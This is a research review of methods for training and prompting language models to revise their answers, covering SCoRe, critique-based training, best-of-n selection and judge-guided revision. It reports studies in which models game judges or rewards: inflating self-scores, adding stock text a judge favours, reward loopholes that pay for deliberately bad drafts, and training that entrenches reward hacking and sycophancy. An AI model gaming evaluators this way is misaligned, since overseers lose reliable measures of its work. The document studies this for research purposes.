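If models revise badly when asked, the obvious response is to train them on good revisions. Kumar and colleagues tried this before developing SCoRe. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered 52.6% of 500 competition maths problems correctly and only 41.4% after a request to correct itself. They collected many two-step attempts from the model and fine-tuned it on selected examples:

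| Training | Draft correct | Revision correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
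| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

If every training example turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model has no examples of when to leave an answer alone. In the second row, it turned more right answers into wrong ones than before. Adding examples of when to leave an answer alone made the model so cautious that, in the fifth row, revision no longer changed whether any answer was right or wrong.

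Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the training examples contain drafts by the original model, but training changes the model, so its new drafts contain different errors. During training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting the old drafts and worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning solves that problem because the model always trains on drafts it has just written, but the second problem remains. Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for a correct second answer, expecting it to learn to correct the first. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon left most of its answers unchanged.

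This happens because two strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to find and fix its mistakes, or to write its best answer first and repeat it. Repeating is easier to learn, but it doesn't help on a new problem where the first answer is wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

SCoRe counters it in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a correct revision, while a strong KL penalty keeps its drafts close to those of the original model. It cannot raise its reward by improving the draft, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, the model earns a reward for both answers. Writing r = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for a revision y' of draft y is

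r(y') + α · (r(y') − r(y))

The second term is the bonus for progress, and its factor α is ideally above 1. If α is 2, the revision earns 3 for correcting a wrong draft, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for making a right answer wrong.

The bonus creates a possible loophole. The draft earns its own reward of 1 or 0, so a wrong draft followed by a right revision earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. A model that maximised the total would do best to get the draft wrong and then correct it. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) says that SCoRe computes the reward for each answer separately, so a wrong draft still earns nothing. The results also show no sign of the problem, since 60.0% of drafts were correct both with and without the bonus.

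The gain from draft to revision fell from 4.4 points with the full method to 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. On the programming test HumanEval, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the untrained model gained only 3 points.

The best-known figure for SCoRe is an improvement of 15.6 points on maths. Revising its answers lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Most of the improvement comes from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems on which revision made a right answer wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2.

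Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers is a stronger baseline. A model trained this way was right on its first attempt 61.8% of the time, while SCoRe's revisions were right 64.4% of the time. SCoRe therefore gained 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, by using two answers per problem instead of one.

### Smaller models, and revision before the draft is finished

SCoRe's first stage can fail on a small model. When Cho and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty on the draft grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They think this happened because the model hardly ever revised its draft. 93% of its wrong second answers were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the penalty meant to keep the draft from changing also kept the revision from changing. Two further runs support this explanation, since training was stable both without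 the penalty and when the researchers first fine-tuned the model to write second answers that differed from its drafts.

Cho and colleagues' own method, CoCoS, drops this penalty and gives the whole attempt a single reward. Rewarding only the improvement, r(y') − r(y), made the model write worse drafts, which left more room for improvement. They therefore add back half of the draft's reward. They also give credit for the share of tests a program passes, not only for passing all of them. On a set of short programming tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 45.0% with its drafts and 54.2% with its revisions. Revising spoiled only 1.8% of its answers.

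Adding back half of the draft's score doesn't entirely remove the incentive to write a bad draft. The reward is r(y') − ½ · r(y), where y is the draft and y' is the revision, so a failed draft followed by a perfect revision earns 1, while two perfect programs earn ½. The drafts were still about as good as those from supervised training, which were 44.2% correct.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, train the model to revise its reasoning while it is still writing. This avoids the problem of a finished draft, but it no longer counts as commit-then-revise because there is no fixed draft. During training, a judge compares the revised answer with several that the model wrote without revising. The revised answer earns 1 if it is clearly better than their average, loses 1 if it is clearly worse, and loses ½ if there is little difference, which discourages pointless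 changes.

Over ten benchmarks, this method, PASR, raised the average score of Qwen3-8B by 8.2 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 55.9 to 61.7. Qwen3-8B also wrote 42% less text after the training. Merely prompting Qwen2.5-7B to work this way lowered its average to 40.2. Han and colleagues also trained both models with SCoRe, which raised Qwen3-8B from 60.9 to 64.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B to 48.2. SCoRe's success with Gemini therefore does not carry over to every model. The highest average for either model came from Self-Refine with access to the correct answers, another sign that finding the errors is the hard part.

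### A revision or another draft?

As with the Follower, the computing power used for revision could instead generate more independent answers. On questions with a short final answer, one of them can then be chosen by majority vote, a method called self-consistency.

Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer GSM8K problems, read one another's answers and then answer again. They compared this form of revision with a vote over the same number of independent answers. One round of revision used six responses per problem and got 83.2% right, while voting got 85.3%. A second round brought the total to nine responses and got 83.0% right, while voting got 88.2%.

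Kumar and colleagues measured the same trade-off for the SCoRe model, which was trained to revise, and got the opposite result. With a budget of 32 solutions per maths problem, voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Training seems to make the difference, since the untrained model's revisions were worse than its drafts. The budget excludes the compute used to reread each draft, which slightly favours revision. Both methods were also tested on the SCoRe model, and a model trained only to give single answers might do better with the vote over independent answers, because its first attempts are more accurate.

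With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Self-Refine with at least three drafts beat a vote over eight answers by four questions on GPQA-Diamond but lost to it by eight questions on BabyVision. The two methods used different amounts of compute, so the comparison is only rough.

For open-ended writing, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined answer with four independent drafts by ChatGPT, and people preferred the refined answer to all four. This suggests that refinement does more than give the model extra chances at a good answer. But four rounds of comments and rewriting take up to nine generations, so the refined answer may have used more than twice as much computation as the four drafts.

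### From right answers to matters of taste

Some of these findings depend on having a right answer. A majority vote works when models can arrive at the same number, but it can't choose among essays, because two models will almost never write the same one. Picking the best of several essay drafts therefore requires a judge, which revision doesn't need.

When quality is a matter of taste, a judge would also have to replace SCoRe's answer checker. Repeated revision may then raise the judge's score without improving the answer.

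The Follower also risks spoiling a good draft, as its results on IFEval showed. SCoRe learned to avoid needless changes because it was rewarded for keeping a right answer right, and spoiling one reduced its reward. The judge in the Follower's main experiments instead penalised unchanged answers. Counting an unchanged answer as a tie would let the model learn to leave a draft alone when it can't improve it.

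Whether a model can improve its draft depends mostly on whether it can find the fault. By rereading, it can notice that a reply is curt or misses the subject, which may be why Self-Refine did so well on dialogue. Other faults depend on the reader, and rereading a one-line summary won't show the model whether this reader wanted a full page. Lee and colleagues found that about one in ten of 159,134 real requests to ChatGPT asked for some kind of refinement. A user who says what is missing gives the model information it could not have got from its draft.

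## What do written critiques add, and what happens when models are trained on revised answers?

A written critique can give the reviser information that isn't in the draft, while a score gives much less. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for the best universities for studying robotics. A reward model scored one answer at −6.5 and another at −0.3. These scores show only that the second answer is better. A language model that compared the two wrote that the first named only one university while the second named five, and it suggested adding job placement rates and industry partnerships.

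Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point about long answers in *HelpSteer3*. If an answer is thousands of words long, a low mark for correctness doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

A critique can also be mistaken, so the source of its content matters a great deal. Researchers have based critiques on written principles, human comments and reward model scores.

### Critiques based on a written principle

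Bai and colleagues provide an early example of training on critiqued and revised answers. They took a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. The model critiqued and revised each reply four times, each time following one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, although the paper's overview mentions only the final ones. They added ordinary helpful answers to the training data to keep the model useful.

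Crowdworkers found the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, even though its training used no human labels of harm. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was less helpful than both other models.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. They measured harm with a preference model trained on human comparisons. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made almost no difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts.

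One explanation is that the revision request already lists the kinds of content to remove, so the reviser has the criteria even without a critique. This would fit the *REFINEBENCH* results, where models improved more from being given the criteria than from being told which ones they had missed. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

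The second stage drops the critiques and returns to a single reward score. The first-stage model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting model significantly more harmless than both the first-stage model and the models trained on human feedback.

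In one version of this stage, the judging model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually ended in a firm choice, with a probability close to 0 or 1, and training on such labels led to more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They trained the preference model on these probabilities, without the written reasoning.

When trained against the score for too long, some models became too harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies.

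### Critiques learned from people

*HelpSteer3*, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses separate models for the draft, the critique and the revision. To train the critique and revision models, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each of 81,642 answers, each writing 2 to 10 sentences that started with how helpful the answer was. Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the answers to follow the comments.

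Early on, many editors ignored the comments and made their own changes. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. They suggest that editors, unlike commenters, had a reason to overlook serious faults, because fixing them meant more work. This is an argument for separating the critic from the reviser, at least when both are people.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to comment on drafts and another to edit them. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Kumar and colleagues had seen similar copying when they trained models to correct themselves.

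To stop the editing model from copying the original answer, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to score good edits above both unchanged answers and edits that ignored the comments. Reinforcement learning against this score ended the copying. The editing model receives critiques as text, but it needed training with a scalar reward to act on them reliably.

In the tests below, the drafts come from Nemotron, a 70B chat model also made by NVIDIA. The critic writes ten comments on each draft, and the editor receives up to three that suggest a change. Language models judge both benchmarks, and Arena Hard has the more difficult prompts:

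| Setup | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained critic and editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Trained critic and editor, no reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained editor without comments, no reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits | 64.6 | 84.6 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of the comments most directly, because the editors' training differed only in the comments. Comments raised the Arena Hard score by 1.9 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that specific feedback helps with hard requests, such as a technical question about cloud software, but not with simple ones, such as how the US states got their names. This is plausible, but the evidence that comments help is weak, because each Arena Hard score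 has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

Using Nemotron for all three roles didn't improve its Arena Hard score. Its comments were four to five times as long as the trained critic's and were often requests for more detail. On a third benchmark, its revised answers averaged 3,587 characters, compared with 2,200 for its drafts.

The system's best Arena Hard score, 92.7, required much more computation. Nemotron wrote eight drafts per prompt, the critic supplied about 16 useful comments on each, and a reward model picked the best of the edited answers. This scored 91.0, and Wang and colleagues raised it to 92.7 by using a newer model to pick the answer. As of 5 March 2025, the system ranked ahead of DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4), although its lead over R1 was within the margin of error.

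A simpler method that uses about the same computation is to write 16 drafts and use the reward model to pick one, without any editing. This scored 88.5, which is 2.5 points lower than the full system with the same reward model.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small test in which three in-house annotators compared the full system's answers with Nemotron's ordinary answers. Of 44 usable prompts, they preferred the full system on 16 and the ordinary answer on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. If neither were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time, so the result favors revision but is far from conclusive.

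### Training on the finished revisions

To get better answers without a revision step, Wang and colleagues ran their full system on about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned three models on the final answers. These are the Arena Hard scores:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

The two Llama models improved greatly, but this doesn't show how much the revision helped. Nemotron wrote the drafts, so the Llama models were learning from a much stronger model as well as from the revisions. The 8B model's answers also more than doubled in length.

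Nemotron's 3.4-point gain is a better measure because the model trained on improved versions of its own drafts. But the gain also includes the effect of the reward model, which chose the best of eight revisions for each prompt.

### Turning a reward model's scores into words

Human comments are expensive to collect. Li and colleagues instead have a language model put a reward model's preferences into words. Their method, Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), works while the model is in use and leaves its parameters unchanged:

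1. The model writes five answers to the prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model receives the answers with the highest and lowest scores and explains why one is better than the other.
3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores these too.
5. The process repeats from the second step, using the best and worst of all the answers so far. After two rounds, the user gets the answer with the highest score.

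The reward model outputs only numbers, so the explanation is the language model's guess at the reasons for them. In the robotics example, the reward model might have scored the longer answer higher because of its length, not because it named more universities.

Li and colleagues tested TPO on a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned only from example responses. For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO, using the same reward model to choose its training pairs. They also included Meta's own chat version of Llama:

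| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| With TPO | 33.0% | 40.5% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Trained with DPO | 32.3% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 63.4% |
| Meta's chat version | 36.9% | 34.9% | 59.0% | 66.4% |

TPO improved every score, but the raw AlpacaEval score rose by 24 points and the length-controlled score by only 5, which suggests that much of the gain on that benchmark came from longer answers. TPO and DPO scored almost the same on the length-controlled measure. The maths result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but the TPO model wrote 15 answers per problem while the others wrote one.

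Two further comparisons help separate the effect of the critique from that of choosing among more answers. In the first, the model repeatedly revised its best answer without a bad one for comparison. For models that already had preference training, this barely raised the reward model's scores, while TPO raised them further. Contrasting a good answer with a bad one therefore seems to help the model identify which answers the reward model scores highly.

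In the second, the reward model picked the best of a larger number of drafts. A GPT-4 judge that had not guided the process preferred TPO's answer over the best of 30 drafts 65.2% of the time, and over the best of 60 drafts 57.5% of the time. By this measure, the critiques helped more than a large number of extra attempts.

The method needs a capable model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reward model's scores fell from one round to the next. The smallest models in *REFINEBENCH* similarly struggled to use a list of their faults.

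TPO can also use more computation than DPO training. Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes about 9.3 quadrillion operations per prompt, while DPO training takes 72,840 quadrillion in total, so TPO has used more after about 7,800 prompts.

In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) extend TPO by having the model analyse several good answers and merge their strengths. They argue that a scalar reward loses information and encourages reward hacking, but their method still uses a reward model to select the answers to merge and the final output. In their tests on a compressed 70B model, merging scored higher than TPO on the second version of Arena Hard (8.5 to 6.0) but lower on maths (28.2 to 32.0).

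### Reinforcement learning with critiques

Critiques can also help during reinforcement learning when a model fails so consistently that it cannot learn from the scores. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, much as RLOO does. If all eight answers in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't change the model.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that uses critiques to help a model learn from its failed answers. A judge gives each answer a score and a critique. The model then reads all its failed answers with their critiques and writes a group of revisions. If the original group did badly enough, a successful revision replaces one of the failures. In a group of eight failures, this raises the average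 reward from 0 to 1/8, so the revision, with a reward of 1, is 7/8 above average. Training then makes the model more likely to write that revision from the prompt alone.

The model also trains on the revisions themselves, because ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes made it worse at revising. These are the average scores on five benchmarks of chat and writing:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
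|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Scores only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Scores and separate critiques (Critique-GRPO) | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters supplied the scores and critiques during training, and GPT-4o judged the results. Adding separate critiques made little difference to either of the models being trained. The larger gains came from GOLF, which also shows the model its other failed attempts. Nearly half of GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama came from one measure, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score.

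GOLF reached the scores-only method's final AlpacaEval score in 80 steps, 2.25 times as fast. But it generates a group of revisions as well as a group of first answers, so each step involves about twice as many answers, and most of the saving disappears when training is measured in answers instead of steps.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents doing tasks that take many steps, such as browsing the web. A critic describes what is likely to follow from an action and explains whether the action was good. The model uses this critique to revise the action, and is then trained to choose the revised action without seeing the critique.

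The method still assumes that all critiques of the possible actions can be ranked from worst to best, for instance by how positive they are, which rules out preference cycles. The critiques may help the model find a better action, but they don't represent any preferences that a score could not.

### When the reviser shares the draft's flaw

In all these methods, something outside the draft guides the revision or checks the result. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens without that guidance. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four flaws:

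- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits loopholes in how a task is graded.
- **Emergent misalignment:** the model behaves badly in general after learning from narrow examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model relies on a misleading cue, such as treating any restaurant review that mentions ambiance as positive.
- **Sycophancy:** the model agrees with users who are wrong, in this case about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

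Each flawed model then drafted answers to new prompts and revised them after a general request for an improved version. The request named no fault and didn't ask for a written critique. Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on its revisions and measured the flaw again. As a comparison, they trained flawed models on their unrevised drafts. The last two columns give the average change in percentage points:

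| Flaw | Average rate before | Trained on revisions | Trained on drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell even without revision, so much of that improvement may come from further training on the model's own answers. Sycophancy rose only with revision, which suggests that revision may have caused the increase. But results varied widely between runs, and the difference in sycophancy was not statistically significant when Africa and Mani compared only matching models and random seeds.

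They suggest that sycophancy persists because it is consistent. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms and was easier to disrupt. A sycophantic reviser is also unlikely to correct a draft that agrees with the user. That would explain why revision fails to remove sycophancy, but not why revision makes it more common.

Sycophancy increased little in instruction-tuned models. It rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. These figures come from one pair of models and are averages over five training methods, only one of which was revision.

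The results for reward hacking were different in larger models. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs on 70B models, by an average of 23 points across the five methods. There was only one run per model and method, so this is tentative evidence that the results for smaller models may not carry over to larger ones.

In one passage of the paper, reward hacking falls by 11.6 points after training on revisions, with a decrease in 80% of runs. Another passage gives 9.9 points and 74%. These percentages match 20 of 25 runs and 20 of 27, so the second set of figures probably includes two additional runs on 70B models.

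The paper's inconsistency about general safety matters more. After training with the various methods, average scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The main text describes this as an increase in harmful compliance, but a passage in the appendix describes it as a restoration of safety. The main text's reading fits the paper's description of the test, in which lower scores are safer.

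The revision request may also have affected the results. In *Constitutional AI*, the same model drafted and revised, so the reviser had the drafter's harmful tendencies, but it was given a written principle describing what to look for. Africa and Mani gave their reviser no such principle. An instruction to check the user's arithmetic might have reduced sycophancy, but they did not test one.

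## Can repeated revision raise the judge's score without raising quality?

Repeated revision can lead a model to game a judge within a single conversation, without any change to the model's parameters. When a judge guides several rounds of revision, each round adds more of what the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that training can produce the same behavior.

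A judge can steer revision by commenting on each draft or by deciding which version to keep. Keeping the highest-scoring version is enough to cause trouble, even if the reviser never learns what the judge likes. Suppose a judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For most answers the score equals the true quality, but answers that score above 0.95 are worthless. The model writes several independent answers, and the judge keeps the one with the highest score:

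| Number of answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the answer kept | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Its average true quality | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

With 64 answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one is worthless but scores above 0.95, and the judge then keeps it. Someone who saw only the scores would think the answers were steadily improving. Unlike independent answers, each revision starts from the last, and the judge's comments may lead the reviser to the overrated answers sooner.

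### Five rounds of essay revision

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether comments and marks alone can have this effect. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. A language model, acting as judge, marked each essay from 1 to 10 on several criteria, gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay. Each round began with the latest version, even if the judge had marked it lower than the one before. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original. Pan and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

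In one published example, a student describes starting a choral speaking team whose members did not turn up to practice. These are some of the judge's marks:

| Version | Depth | Details | Style | Grammar and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| First rewrite | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second rewrite | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Second rewrite, marked again | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge complained that the essay lacked vivid sensory descriptions. The author changed "Muddy water clung to my pants as I made each step" to "Each step splashed muddy water onto my pants", and made similar changes elsewhere. These changes added hardly any new details, but the mark for details rose from 5 to 8. When the judge then asked for deeper reflection, the author added two closing sentences about trust and leadership, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The author resubmitted the essay unchanged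 in the next round, and the mark for details fell by two points, so the marks were noisy as well as generous.

To measure quality independently, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them marked each essay using the judge's rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same run, so they could not reward a version for coming later or for following advice.

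The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. As GPT-3.5 revised the essays, the judge's marks rose well above the annotators' marks, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The annotators agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but on the other criteria they thought the essays either stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse.

GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the annotators' marks rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to this problem, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

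### The effect of a shared history

Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the model mark each essay without seeing the conversation. With GPT-3.5, the second copy's marks stayed close to the annotators'. The two copies had the same parameters and used the same rubric, so the inflation in the judge's marks must have come largely from the conversation.

That result weakens one explanation that Pan and colleagues suggest. Since the author and the judge are the same model, they may make the same errors in judging essays, and revision may drift toward essays that both misjudge. But those errors should have affected the second copy's scores too. It seems more likely that the judge's standard shifted during the conversation, which showed that the author had followed the judge's advice. The judge may have given higher scores for that.

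In a further comparison, the author and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three rounds of the conversation, giving four combinations. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's marks rose clearly above the annotators', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

This suggests that whether the judge and author share a history matters more than how long that history is. But it is hard to explain why a judge that sees three rounds would inflate its marks less when the author sees only one. Each combination also started from the same 23 essays, a sample so small that a real difference might not reach significance. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as author and judge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a shared history from that of shared parameters.

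The experiment shows that a judge's scores can rise within a conversation while readers see no improvement. It covers one kind of writing and two models from 2023, so we can't infer from it how often this happens with current models.

### Side effects and self-preference

Repeated revision can also do harm even when the judge's scores are accurate. Pan and colleagues describe a study from the same year, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. That study used simulated people instead of human raters.

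*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied models that judge their own revisions, mainly in translation into English from languages with relatively little training data, such as Yoruba and Igbo. A model translated a sentence, listed its own errors and tried again, for ten rounds. Each error took points off the translation's score, up to a maximum of 25. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's own score could never fall, even if the revisions were no better than the original.

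GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as saying that "four rats without diabetes" had developed the disease. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but it didn't correct the error about diabetes. GPT-4 deducted 11 points from its first translation and none from its last, while a human rater deducted 11 from both.

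The human rater, a graduate student, scored 50 Yoruba examples from before and after the ten rounds. On average, GPT-4's score for its own translations was 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 at the end. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The rater found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations. One rater is weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with reference translations gave the same result.

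The revisions did score higher for fluency and ease of understanding on another automatic measure, which may be partly why the models preferred them. But a fluent translation can still be wrong, and readers who don't know Yoruba have less reason to suspect a mistranslation when it reads well.

Accurate outside feedback largely solved the problem. When a separate model with access to the reference translation marked the errors but did not correct them, GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice within two revisions. The human rater then deducted only one point.

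### Choosing from too many answers

Many revision methods generate several candidates in each round and use a judge to pick one. With five revisions in each of ten rounds, the judge has 50 chances to overrate a candidate. Xu and colleagues measured this effect with independent translations. When Llama 2 7B selected the translation it rated highest from 32 of its own, it overrated that translation by 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single translation.

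In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that in best-of-n selection, the average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of answers, n, grows. In the example at the start of this section, that average is n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n + 1), which peaks at four answers.

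Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, depending on the judge's errors, even though they call the rise and fall inevitable. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, for example, quality keeps rising as candidates are added, although the score overstates the improvement. Quality falls when the judge's worst errors are concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

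Since the theorem implies that quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows, developers can measure quality on a sample of answers and choose the number of candidates at which it peaks. They need some trustworthy scores for this, either from people or from a judge that is too expensive to use every time.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows how large the fall can be on questions with a right answer. A 3B Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model picked one. The researchers also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A small network learns to predict how the reward model internally represents typical answers, and its prediction error is large for unfamiliar ones. Subtracting that error from the score makes the reward model less likely to pick the kind of answer it can't judge reliably.

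| Questions | Reward model, best result | Reward model, 512 answers | With penalty, best result | With penalty, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical of 512 answers did better still, with 22.1% correct. Stronger models and judges will have different limits, so these figures don't show how many candidates are safe in general.

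A judge's accuracy on ordinary test pairs may not reveal this weakness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this accuracy may not match performance in best-of-n selection. An answer that scores higher than 500 others is rare among ordinary test pairs, but best-of-n selection picks it every time.

### Evidence from newer models

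This kind of gaming has also appeared in commercial systems. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes AI agents that review contracts and code. A model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, and the system keeps changes that raise the agent's score. In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewritten instructions told the agent to begin every explanation with stock text full of terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

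The text being revised here is a prompt rather than an answer to a user, but the process is the same and no model's parameters changed. The exact figures deserve caution because the two percentages probably cover different cases, since none of the test sets that Wahi lists has a size that could produce both. All the models also came from one family.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tested revision on 984 scientific papers. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and then edited it in response, for ten rounds. They also had the model score the unedited papers again, to see how much the scores varied by chance:

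| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| General request to improve | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The abstract reports that revision raised the scores of 36% of papers, but the scores of 27% rose without any edits. Cosmetic editing therefore had a real but small effect. Allowing the model to invent evidence didn't raise scores more than cosmetic editing did, perhaps because the model rarely invented any or because the changes made papers inconsistent. No human reviewers read the edited papers, some of which may have become clearer and deserved higher scores.

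*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to draft patents. A separate judge scored each draft from 1 to 10, and its report guided four rounds of revision. At the model's lowest reasoning setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71. Asking the model for improvements without showing it the report raised the average to 6.33, so most of the gain did not depend on the judge's feedback.

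A patent attorney also scored 22 drafts. The judge's overall scores were 1.85 points higher on average, though the two broadly agreed on which drafts were better (correlation 0.72). They agreed mainly on the figures (0.83) and the technical disclosure (0.62). The correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the legal claims. The attorney would probably also favor revisions that improve the figures, but a higher score from the judge for the claims is weak evidence that the claims are stronger. These correlations compare drafts with one another, so they don't show whether the attorney would see improvement from one round to the next.

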